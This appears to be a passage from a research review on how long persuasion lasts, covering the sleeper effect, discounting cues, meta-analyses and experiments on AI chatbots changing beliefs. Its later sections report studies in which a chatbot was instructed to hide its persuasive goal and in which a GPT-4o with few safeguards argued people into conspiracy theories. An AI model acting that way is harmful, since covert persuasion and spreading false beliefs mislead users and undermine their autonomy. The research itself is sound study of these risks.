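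To test whether changes of mind last longer when people think more about the arguments, researchers need to vary how much people think. One early experiment changed how much the topic mattered to participants. One argument from a likable speaker persuaded people more than five from an unlikable speaker when the topic mattered little, but the five arguments did slightly better when it mattered a lot. The experiment also supported the prediction that changes of opinion based on arguments would last longer than those based on the speaker. Other researchers compare people who differ in how much they enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* reports a field experiment in which this trait was related to how long attitudes lasted. But people who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or know more about the subject, so such a relationship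 is weaker evidence than an experiment that makes some people think harder.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel's *The Effects of Source Credibility* (2010) combined 54 data sets in which researchers had measured attitudes at least twice, with an average delay of about two weeks. Most theories predict that a speaker's credibility matters more to people who are less able or motivated to think about the message. The analysis found this only when people had no earlier attitude to the subject and could not form one from the message. In those cases, the influence of credibility faded quickly, as predicted. The analysis did not find this pattern among people who already had an opinion, as most voters do on most well-known political issues.

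Kumkale and colleagues also take a lasting effect as a sign that people thought carefully, and a fading one as a sign that they relied on cues. That inference is reasonable if the model is right, but it can't also serve as evidence for the model, because any lasting effect would then confirm it.

### Running evaluations and rebuilt opinions

Another explanation builds on the distinction that Hill and colleagues used to explain why the effects of ads faded sooner in less prominent races. Some people store an opinion and adjust it as information arrives, while others rebuild their opinion from memory whenever someone asks for it.

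Some experimental evidence suggests that the evaluations people form as they take in information outlast their memory of the reasons for them. The political scientists Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau reported in 1995 that people soon forgot most of what they had read about two fictitious candidates, but their preferences still reflected how they had judged the material while reading it.

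People who care about an issue are likely both to keep a running evaluation and to think carefully, so the two often go together. But the explanations based on them can make different predictions. A person may decide within seconds that she likes a candidate's manner and store that verdict. If storing a verdict makes it last, she may keep it for months, while the elaboration likelihood model predicts that it will fade because it came from a cue. Conversely, a student who thinks hard about both sides of a debate to summarise them for an exam may never decide who is right, so she would have no verdict to keep.

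### Messages that arrive at different times

The distinction matters most when people hear both sides weeks apart. Suppose an argument for a tax raises support by 10 points, an argument against it lowers support by 10, and 40% of each effect remains after six weeks. If people hear both on voting day, the effects cancel out. If they hear the argument for the tax six weeks before the vote and the argument against it on the day, the net effect is 4 − 10 = −6 points. In the opposite order, it is +6. The order of the arguments can therefore decide whether a majority supports the tax.

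Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied such sequences in two experiments published in 2010. Opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. But people who processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

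The later message can win either because the earlier effect faded by itself or because the later message displaced it. Researchers can tell which by adding a group that hears only the first argument. If that group's support is 4 points above the control group's on voting day, the −6 is just the sum of that remaining effect and the second argument's own effect of −10. If it is still 10 points above, the two effects should have cancelled out, so the second argument must also have removed 6 points of the first one's effect.

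The exceptions in Chong and Druckman's experiments are what one would expect if some people keep a running evaluation of an issue and update it with each message. They can judge a new message against their existing opinion, while people who rebuild their opinion each time rely mainly on the latest message. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman later found that people who are motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend them against later opposing messages, although this depends on the circumstances. A late reply therefore has the advantage with most people, but it may come too late for those who make up their minds early.

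### What careful thought does not explain

The canvassing results do not fit easily with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that attitude change lasts longer when it comes from careful thought. Voters who heard only arguments and corrections did not change their minds, while voters who also exchanged stories did, and their new attitudes lasted for months. Kalla and Broockman point to research suggesting that stories persuade partly because people who are absorbed in a story argue back less. That sounds more like a lack of scrutiny than careful thought.

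Defenders of the model can reply that the arguments alone had no measurable effect to begin with, so the comparison shows what persuaded voters but not whether an effect of arguments would have lasted. They can also argue that the full conversations may have involved more thought, since the conversations averaged 11 minutes rather than 5 and the canvassers encouraged voters to draw their own conclusions from the stories and say them aloud.

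One of the later experiments makes the second reply less convincing. In one version of the conversation, canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing what had happened to her in a restaurant, and discussed it with them. Only 12% of these voters told a story of their own, compared with 69% in the fuller version. Both versions had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, so voters apparently didn't need to recall their own experiences. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference between the versions, though, and discussing a video can still make people think. The experiments in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) support the idea that hearing about another person's experience is what matters.

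Product reviews raise a similar problem. A summary of many reviews is better evidence than one reviewer's story, so people who think carefully should give it more weight. Yet in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the effect of statistics faded much faster than that of stories. Stories may simply be easier to remember. The model could account for this if people also think more about stories, but someone would have to measure that thinking separately.

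Coppock and colleagues repeated their opinion-piece experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, who should have been better able than most people to assess an argument about policy. The articles moved them by 0.28 standard deviations on average, less than they had moved the online workers, and about half of the effect remained after ten days in both groups. If the ability to think about an argument makes its effect last, the professionals should have kept a larger share. But they spent an average of 17 seconds less on the articles, so they may not have thought about them any harder, and the share that remains is hard to estimate precisely when the initial effect is small.

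No one has yet explained why the effect of the opinion pieces stopped fading after ten days, or why the Miami conversations had about twice the effect of later ones on the same subject. Kalla and Broockman had expected the later conversations to have a smaller effect because the organisations involved had less experience with long conversations. If they are right, the size and duration of a change of mind may depend on the canvasser's skill as well as the script.

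## The sleeper effect: persuasion that grows after a delay

In 1949, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported that a propaganda film had a larger effect on US soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days, and they named this delayed increase the sleeper effect. The US Army had shown the soldiers the film, *The Battle of Britain*, during the Second World War (*Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect*). The psychologists surveyed different soldiers at each time and compared them with soldiers who hadn't seen the film. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), the difference between viewers and non-viewers grew between the two surveys, and agreement among the viewers rose significantly.

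One of the researchers' explanations was that soldiers remembered the film's message but forgot that it came from a source they distrusted. The study couldn't test this because every viewer got the film from the same source. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) also pointed out that the effect appeared on only some of the survey's questions, and that the researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones. When a survey has many questions, agreement will rise on a few of them by chance.

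### Absolute effects, relative effects and backfires

Later researchers varied the source themselves. Suppose listeners hear a speech for the local tax and then learn that the speaker works for the firm that would repair the bridge. Her job is a discounting cue, a reason to distrust the message. Other listeners hear the same speech from an independent auditor, whose reputation is an acceptance cue, a reason to trust it. The invented figures below are differences from a control group that heard no speech.

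| | Firm's speaker, right after | Firm's speaker, six weeks later | Auditor, right after | Auditor, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Relative sleeper effect | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Backfire that wears off | −6 | −1 | 10 | 4 |

In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement with a discounted message rises over time, and by more than it does in the control group. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement doesn't rise relative to the control group, but the discounted message loses less influence than a trusted one. For example, if an auditor's advantage over a firm's speaker shrinks from 7 points to 1 only because the auditor's effect has faded, the sleeper effect is relative.

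A relative sleeper effect can arise without any unusual memory process. If both messages kept 40% of their effect, the effect of the auditor's message would fall from 10 points to 4, and that of the message from the firm's speaker would fall from 3 to 1.2. The discounted message would lose fewer points only because its initial effect was smaller.

A message backfires when it moves people away from the position it argues for. In the table, listeners move 5 points towards the tax both in the absolute sleeper effect and when the backfire wears off, but after the backfire they never become more favourable than people who heard nothing. Gillig and Greenwald observed a real case with a message recommending massive daily doses of vitamin C. At first, it left people less convinced than the control group. Agreement had risen by the second survey but was still below the control group's. Without a control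 group, the rise would have looked like a sleeper effect.

### Why distrust might fade before the message does

The original explanation was that people forget the source sooner than the content. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this by attributing articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines to a trustworthy source for some readers and an untrustworthy one for others. Readers discounted the untrustworthy sources at first, but their scepticism faded. Most could still name the source at the later survey, though, so forgetting didn't seem to be the reason.

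Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people stop connecting the message with its source, which psychologists call dissociation. A listener may still be able to say that the speaker worked for the construction firm, but not think of it when asked about the tax. If so, a reminder should bring the distrust back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. By Kumkale and Albarracín's calculation, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded of the distrusted source just before the later survey, and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the confidence interval for each change includes zero.

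*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) offered a different account, called differential decay. It treats the message and the cue as two communications that push opinion in opposite directions. If the cue's effect fades faster, the message's effect emerges. A listener may remember both the speech and the warning after the warning has stopped affecting how she feels about the tax.

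The accounts differ on whether the order of message and cue matters. Dissociation alone gives no reason for it to matter, since the link between message and cue could weaken in either order. Differential decay predicts a sleeper effect mainly when the cue comes after the message. Earlier experiments had found that when people hear two opposing messages in close succession, the second has more influence at first but the first has more influence later. Pratkanis and colleagues also suggest that people who learn of the cue before reading the message argue with it as they read, and so never form a favourable view that could emerge later.

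Forgetting is harder to separate from dissociation, because someone who fails to name the source may have lost the memory or may just need a better prompt. In Bayesian terms the two would have the same result, since a person who doesn't recall that a source is unreliable has no reason to discount its evidence.

### A formula for delayed persuasion

Pratkanis and colleagues presented differential decay as a diagram of two falling curves. If both effects decay at constant rates, the combined effect is

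E(t) = m·exp(−at) − c·exp(−bt).

Here m is the initial effect of the message, c is the amount the cue initially takes away, and a and b are their rates of decay. The term exp(−at) is the share of the message's effect that remains at time t.

E(t) rises for as long as the cue loses points faster than the message does. At time t the cue is losing b·c·exp(−bt) points a week and the message is losing a·m·exp(−at). At the peak these are equal. Dividing one by the other gives exp((b − a)t) = bc/am, so the peak comes at

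t = ln(bc/am)/(b − a).

Suppose the speech is worth 10 points and the cue initially cancels all of them, so m = c = 10. Let the rates be a = 0.05 and b = 0.5 per week, so that the half-life is about 14 weeks for the speech's effect and about ten days for the cue's. The net effect peaks at ln(10)/0.45, or 5.1 weeks, when 7.7 points of the speech's effect and 0.8 points of the cue's remain, putting support about 7 points above the control group's.

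| Week | Message's effect | Amount the cue takes away | E(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 52 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A researcher who surveyed people only right after the speech would conclude that it had no effect. One who surveyed them only after one week and 20 weeks would measure 3.4 and 3.7 points, which looks like a stable effect, and would miss the peak in between. Because the cue hides persuasion for a while but doesn't add any, the measured effect is never larger than what remains of the message's own effect.

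The rise depends on a strong cue that fades much faster than the message. If the cue takes away only 3 of the 10 points, E(t) starts at 7 and peaks at 8, a rise too small for most experiments to detect. If it takes away 1 point, E(t) never rises. If the cue cancels the whole message but fades only twice as fast, E(t) peaks at 2.5 points in week 14. If the cue takes away 12 points, E(t) starts at −2, so the message backfires at first and the growth in the first few days only reverses that.

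The formula fits some cues better than others. If the message fades faster than the cue, E(t) becomes negative, which means that people who have forgotten the speech end up opposing the tax because of the warning. This could happen if the warning itself argues against the tax. It makes little sense if the warning only reveals who employs the speaker, because then nothing remains to distrust. For that kind of cue, it is more natural to assume that distrust removes a share of whatever effect the message still has:

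E(t) = m·exp(−at) × (1 − d·exp(−bt)),

where d is the share removed at first. If d is 1, the effect starts at zero and then rises even if the distrust fades more slowly than the message. So a sleeper effect doesn't by itself show that the cue faded faster.

### The search for a reliable effect

By the early 1970s, about three quarters of the recent survey textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the sleeper effect as established. But Capon and Hulbert (1973) reviewed the evidence in *The Sleeper Effect* and found that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions, in subsets of people divided by personality. Gillig and Greenwald found no laboratory experiment with a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted message. Several researchers had reported a relative effect as a sleeper effect.

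Gillig and Greenwald had also run seven experiments, with 656 people in the analysis. Participants watched a message about a health topic, such as an attack on the widespread use of penicillin. In some experiments the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" who opposed most modern medicine. In others, participants learned that the content was not necessarily factual. After 10 to 14 days, agreement with the distrusted messages had not risen. The experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on the 15-point scale, so a sizeable effect under these conditions is unlikely. The first three experiments also included a trusted source, whose influence declined when participants had received no counterarguments beforehand, producing the familiar relative effect. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that if the sleeper effect exists, they did not know under what conditions it occurs.

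In 1978, Charles Gruder and colleagues replied that most experiments had never tested the effect fairly. They listed four conditions for a fair test. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the cue must completely cancel its effect at first. People must then dissociate the cue from the message, and this must happen before the message loses all its influence. If the cue removes only half of the effect, or people forget the message within days, the absence of a rise in persuasion isn't evidence against dissociation.

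In one of their experiments, students read an article against a four-day working week, with one of five discounting cues. Some cues were an editor's note calling the conclusion false. Others were phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which tend to provoke resistance. Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated the effects in standard deviations:

| Discounting cue | Effect right after | Later change in agreement |
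|---|---|---|
| Note that didn't restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Pressuring phrases | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Note that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Pressuring phrases and note without restatement | 0.07 | +0.44 |
| Pressuring phrases and note with restatement | −0.02 | +0.39 |

Agreement rose most after the cues that had almost completely cancelled the message's effect. In each row the two figures add up to between 0.37 and 0.51, as if every cue had worn off and left about the same effect from the message. Chance could explain part of this pattern, though, because a group that happens to score low in the first survey will tend to score higher in the second, whatever cue it received.

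Pratkanis and colleagues then looked for a procedure that would reliably produce the effect. Their abstract describes 16 computer-controlled experiments and a replication of the four-day-week experiment. Kumkale and Albarracín count 17 experiments, including the replication.

In the computer experiments, 478 people read many short messages about consumer products or public policy in one session of about an hour. The delay was the number of other screens between a message and the question about it. The first four experiments put the source before the message and found only relative sleeper effects. When the researchers moved the source to two screens after the message, agreement rose by 0.31 standard deviations, but a close repeat of that experiment found a rise of only 0.04.

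Further attempts led to a procedure in which participants picked out the message's best argument, received the discounting cue, and immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. In one experiment, persuasion then rose by 0.08. With longer messages, there was no significant rise in the next experiment, and the rise in the one after that soon disappeared. The cue's timing apparently mattered, but the effect was tiny. Across the computer experiments, persuasion rose by an average of 0.065 when the cue came after the message and did not rise when the cue came before or with it.

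The replication used a much longer delay. Most of the 400 students read the article against the four-day week or a shortened version of it, while a control group read about an unrelated subject. Six weeks later, interviewers pretending to conduct a separate survey reached 294 of the students by phone. The strongest cue combined an editor's note with pressuring phrases. When it followed the full article, agreement was initially close to the control group's level, then rose significantly, by 0.30. With the shortened article the rise was 0.23 and only marginally significant, and when the cue came first there was no rise. Only 8.4% of students could correctly recall what the editor's note said. This is good evidence that an absolute sleeper effect can occur, but it comes from a single article that may have been unusually well suited to producing one, and Gruder and colleagues had found no rise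 with a message about a traffic law.

### The 2004 meta-analysis

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They included only experiments that measured opinions at least twice after a persuasive message with a working discounting cue. The first delayed survey came an average of 18 days after the message. The table shows how agreement changed between the first and the later survey, in standard deviations.

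| Group | Data sets | People | Change in agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message with an acceptance cue | 47 | 1,589 | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message without a cue | 17 | 517 | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 72 | 2,480 | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 |
| No message | 13 | 425 | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.20 |

Agreement with discounted messages rose slightly, and the confidence interval excludes zero. But agreement rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so there was no absolute sleeper effect on average. Agreement with trusted messages fell over the same period, so the overall result was a relative sleeper effect. People who received a discounted message did not drift back towards the control group, as they would have if the relative effect had arisen only because both messages lost the same proportion of their effects.

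The comparison with controls is less certain than the matching figures suggest, because only 13 data sets included opinion change over time in a group without a message. Direct comparisons at each survey instead suggest an increase, with the effect of discounted messages, E(t), rising from 0.19 right after the message to 0.30 at the later survey. But the first figure comes from 26 data sets and the second from 22, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could reflect a small absolute effect or just a difference between the sets of experiments. The initial effect of 0.19 also means that the typical cue did not completely cancel its message, so many of the experiments did not meet Gruder and colleagues' conditions.

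Most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. The median discounting group had 27 people. If a group that size has its agreement measured twice, and agreement truly rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the rise will be statistically significant only about 15% of the time. So forty years of contradictory results are unsurprising, even if the effect was the same throughout.

The average also conceals differences between procedures. Agreement rose most when the cue followed the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments:

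| Change in agreement | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Low or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| High knowledge of the topic | +0.02 | +0.25 |

When the topic affected people's own important goals and the cue came last, the rise was 0.26. Kumkale and Albarracín put the average under such favourable conditions at 0.25, significantly more than the rise in the control groups, and so an absolute sleeper effect. (One sentence in their discussion places the cue first in these conditions, but their tables place it last.)

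The elaboration likelihood model predicted this combination. Only people who have thought about the arguments retain much that could influence them later, and a warning given before the arguments may make people ignore them. Two experiments that varied or measured thinking more directly fit the prediction. In one, agreement later rose by 0.59 among people told to imagine themselves driving a new car while they considered an advertisement for it, and fell by 0.26 among people not given that instruction. In the other, agreement rose among people who enjoy thinking but not among people who don't, although the confidence intervals for both groups included zero.

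The evidence for these conditions is narrower than the number of data sets suggests. Of the ten data sets that combined a relevant topic with a cue after the message, eight used the same article against the four-day week (six from Gruder and colleagues' experiments and two from the replication). Kumkale and Albarracín checked that their findings held without Pratkanis and colleagues' experiments, but that check still included the six data sets from Gruder and colleagues. The apparent benefit of these conditions may therefore reflect one effective article that happened to be relevant to students and easy to discredit.

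The meta-analysis also found that the sleeper effect was larger when the initial effect was closer to zero. That supports the idea that the cue has to suppress the message, but as in the experiment with five cues, chance variation in the first survey would produce the same relationship. Only 11 data sets recorded how many people remembered the cue. In those, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered it, so forgetting is again a possible explanation.

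The length of the delay made no detectable difference. Differential decay is consistent with this, because an effect that rises and then falls can be the same size after two weeks as after ten. But a theory that fits both a rise and no rise is hard to refute unless researchers survey people at several times, and most of the experiments had only two surveys.

*Reviving the Sleeper Effect* (Riffat, 2024) did not find the expected pattern. Riffat varied the timing and credibility of the cue and how often 200 online participants received the message, then surveyed them again after a week. Participants who received it once agreed more than those who received it twice, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would suggest. The study found no change over time, but Riffat attributes this to how it standardised its attitude scores, so the result is only weak evidence against the sleeper effect.

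### Weak messages from credible sources

A bad argument can also be a reason to discount a message. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) reasoned in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* that people might later forget how poor the arguments were and remember only that the speaker seemed competent.

In the first of three experiments, 215 students evaluated advertisements for a fictitious party in a student election. Some saw candidates who lacked credibility make strong arguments, such as a promise to negotiate higher pay for work-study jobs. Others saw credible candidates make weak arguments, such as a plan to install cameras so students could check the registrar's queue from home. After giving their opinions, students answered questions that directed their attention to either the candidates or the arguments. About 45 minutes later,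 they gave their opinions again.

Across the experiments, agreement rose over time when people had focused on a credible source that gave weak arguments, or on strong arguments from a source that lacked credibility. What people recalled at the second survey helped explain why the increase depended on their focus. The pattern also held in the third experiment, which used another topic and a two-week delay.

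This undermines the assumption that people lose track of the source sooner than the arguments. In the formula, m could equally be the effect of a trusted speaker and c the damage done by her weak arguments. If people leave a conversation thinking mainly about how knowledgeable a speaker or chatbot seemed, the speaker's or chatbot's influence could grow even though they found the arguments unconvincing at the time.

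Researchers have started to rely on such short delays. The design of *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how retracted information keeps affecting people, assumes that the immediate influence of a source's credibility disappears within 45 minutes. The meta-analysis doesn't support this as a general rule. When discounting cues came before the message, persuasion usually didn't rise at all, even after weeks.

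### Could the protection from a chatbot's disclosure fade?

A chatbot's disclosure that it is trying to persuade people could act as a discounting cue. If so, the disclosure might reduce the chatbot's influence at first, but people could later remember its arguments without recalling the disclosure.

Some labels give people no reason to distrust a message. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a test of such a label, run a few days before the rule took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its persuasive goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions. Support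 for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the label alone, and by only 6.3 with the label and instructions.

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) similarly found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that even detailed warnings about chatbots that flatter their users changed how people saw the AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. Of these disclosures, only the one revealing the chatbot's instructions clearly worked as a discounting cue, and it removed only about half of the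 shift.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes right after the conversation and reported no follow-up, so their experiment doesn't show whether the protection lasts.

The timing of the disclosure suggests that an absolute sleeper effect is unlikely. People saw the chatbot's instructions before the conversation, and in the meta-analysis, cues that came before the message led to almost no later rise in persuasion. People who had seen the instructions also reported more counterarguing. If they rejected the arguments during the conversation, forgetting the warning later would not make them agree. The effect is more likely if the disclosure comes afterwards, for example if a journalist reveals a week later that a campaign had been running the chatbot, because people will already have taken in the arguments without suspicion.

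But the protection could disappear without an absolute sleeper effect. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' earlier experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Applying that figure to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's shifts gives two possible results:

| | Right after | After a month, if the disclosure still halves the effect | After a month, if the disclosure no longer matters |
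|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Disclosure of the instructions | 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Protection | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

In the last column, the disclosure no longer protects anyone, yet the effect among people who saw it has fallen from 6.3 points to 5.0. A follow-up of this group alone would show what looks like ordinary decay. To detect the loss of protection, researchers would need to compare this group with people who had the same conversation without the disclosure.

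Such a comparison needs a larger experiment. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the protection to within about 2.4 points. If all of them came back after a month, with opinions as varied as before, a true difference of 2.5 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it nine times out of ten would take about 1,250 returning participants in each group. The researchers could also remind a random half of the participants about the disclosure just before the survey, as Kelman and Hovland did. If the reminder lowered support for the policy, it would mean that people still remembered the disclosure but no longer thought of it without prompting.

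Research on false news gives some reason to expect the effect of a discounting cue to fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* treated a warning label on a false story as a discounting cue and found that warnings helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. A returning bias isn't the same as a sleeper effect, since people may have gone back to believing what suits their party.

The harm that could result from forgetting a disclosure depends on how much of the original persuasion remains. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on expert persuaders, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points after five to ten months, so even if people had completely forgotten a disclosure by then, only about that much persuasion could have returned. The risk is greatest in the first few weeks, while the arguments still have much of their force. Persuasion can also grow after a delay for other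 reasons. One experiment reported stronger moral shifts two weeks after a chatbot conversation than right after it, but this does not show that a discounting cue had worn off.

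## How long belief change lasts after conversations with AI

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) gave the first prominent evidence that a conversation with an AI can change a belief for months. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarised each theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. The model then spent about eight minutes trying to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. The control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

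In the first experiment, with 774 believers, confidence fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The researchers surveyed people again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation at either point. After two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points in each direction. If the control group's beliefs were equally stable, at least about 86% of the effect remained. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

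The change also spread to theories that the conversation had not covered. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Among the theories a person had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, a difference of 6.1 points. Two months later the difference was still 5.3 points. The fall in the control group reflects regression to the mean. Some ratings are high partly by chance, so ratings selected for being high tend to be lower the next time.

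Costello and colleagues later studied conspiracy theories that were only days old. Besides the experiment after the killing of Charlie Kirk, they ran one in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024. Arguing with an AI lowered people's belief in their own theory about the shooting by about 7 points compared with the control group. Two months later, after another gunman hid on Trump's property, 270 of the original believers answered questions about that incident. Those who had argued with the AI had about half the odds, compared with the control group, of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

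The results of the Kirk follow-up were less clear. It found no measurable effect on beliefs about the church attack in Michigan. The conversations lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later, but this was barely significant. When the team adjusted for which participants came back, the estimate fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. The follow-ups asked about new events and other theories, so they can't show how much of the original change remained. The team also found no significant sleeper effect, though the study could easily have missed a small one.

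### False beliefs and corrections

An AI can also push people towards a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans each chatted with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The researchers then told the misled participants that they had been misled, and an AI rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. This lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and the correction lowered it by 15.4.

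The correction came straight after the false conversation, so these figures don't show how long the correction lasts. The false arguments and the correction may fade at different rates. If after a month the arguments had kept 80% of their effect and the correction 50%, belief would be 10.9 − 9.6 = 1.3 points above its starting level, even though the correction had at first more than reversed the arguments' effect. Sleeper effects are also most likely when the correction follows the message, as it did here. But this correction addressed both the arguments and their source, so people who forgot the warning about the source might still remember why the claims were wrong.

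Evidence on how long false beliefs last after conversations with AI is scarce, because researchers could hardly justify leaving people misinformed for two months to find out. In the 2024 experiment, almost all the durable changes were towards the truth, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true. The experiment therefore can't show how long a false belief would last if nobody corrected it.

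### Political attitudes after a month

Changes in political attitudes have faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the first of their three 2025 experiments, in which British adults talked to GPT-4o about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recontacted Americans who had talked to an AI supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The table compares these results with the 2024 conspiracy experiment and the follow-up on expert persuaders. Effects are in points out of 100.

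| Follow-up | What people rated | Delay | Immediate effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Their own conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policies | 1 month | About 10 | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | Over a month | About 2 to 4 | 26% to 34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 14% |
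| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: humans | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 5% |

In the 2025 experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. That was 41% more, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points for the conversation. About 4 points were left after a month. The American effects were smaller. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports initial shifts of two to four points among people who talked to an AI supporting the candidate they opposed, so a third of the effect is roughly one point. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people also knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effects of covert persuasion might last for a shorter or longer time.

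The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* answers critics who expect such shifts to be volatile and inconsequential by citing the finding that a third of the effect remained. Lin and colleagues got this figure by testing whether the people who changed most during the conversation were also the furthest from their starting point a month later. The slope of this relationship was 0.34, which they interpret as the share of the change that lasted. They did not calculate it by comparing the two groups of voters at the follow-up.

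They chose this method because it needs fewer participants. They simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and persistence. The slope was statistically significant in 85% of them, while a direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up was significant in only 41%.

The slope can be positive even if none of the AI's effect remains. A voter whose settled view of a candidate is 60 out of 100 might carelessly enter 55 before the conversation. If she then enters 60 right afterwards and again a month later, the AI will appear to have changed her mind lastingly. The team adjusted for the first rating, but this removes only part of the problem because that rating contains the error.

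A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how large this bias could be. Suppose settled opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5, and the changes caused by the conversation have a standard deviation of 10. Even if those changes had completely disappeared by the follow-up, the slope would be 0.16. Lin and colleagues' simulations couldn't reveal this bias because they assumed that the first two ratings contained no error.

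Comparing the two groups directly avoids the problem and gives a remaining effect on candidate preference of 26% of the original, which was not significantly different from zero. The effects on how people said they would vote were erratic. Right after the conversation, the AI had raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points and the share intending to vote for Trump by 2.2. At the follow-up, the Harris effect was almost unchanged at 3.0 points, while the Trump effect had nearly disappeared, at 0.04. Both effects were probably too small for the follow-up to measure how much of them lasted.

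The "persistence coefficient" that Costello and colleagues used after the Kirk experiment is the same kind of slope. They estimated that 12% of people's change of mind carried over to beliefs about the church attack and 19% to other conspiracy theories. These shares did not differ significantly between people who had argued with the AI and the control group. The team had expected this because the coefficient includes changes of mind from any source. However, random error in the first rating would produce the same pattern, since it affects every group.

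### AI and human persuaders after ten months

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026 covered a much longer period. It included people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters and professional canvassers. Nobody had told the participants whether their partner was human. 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, which was significantly above zero. The human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.9.

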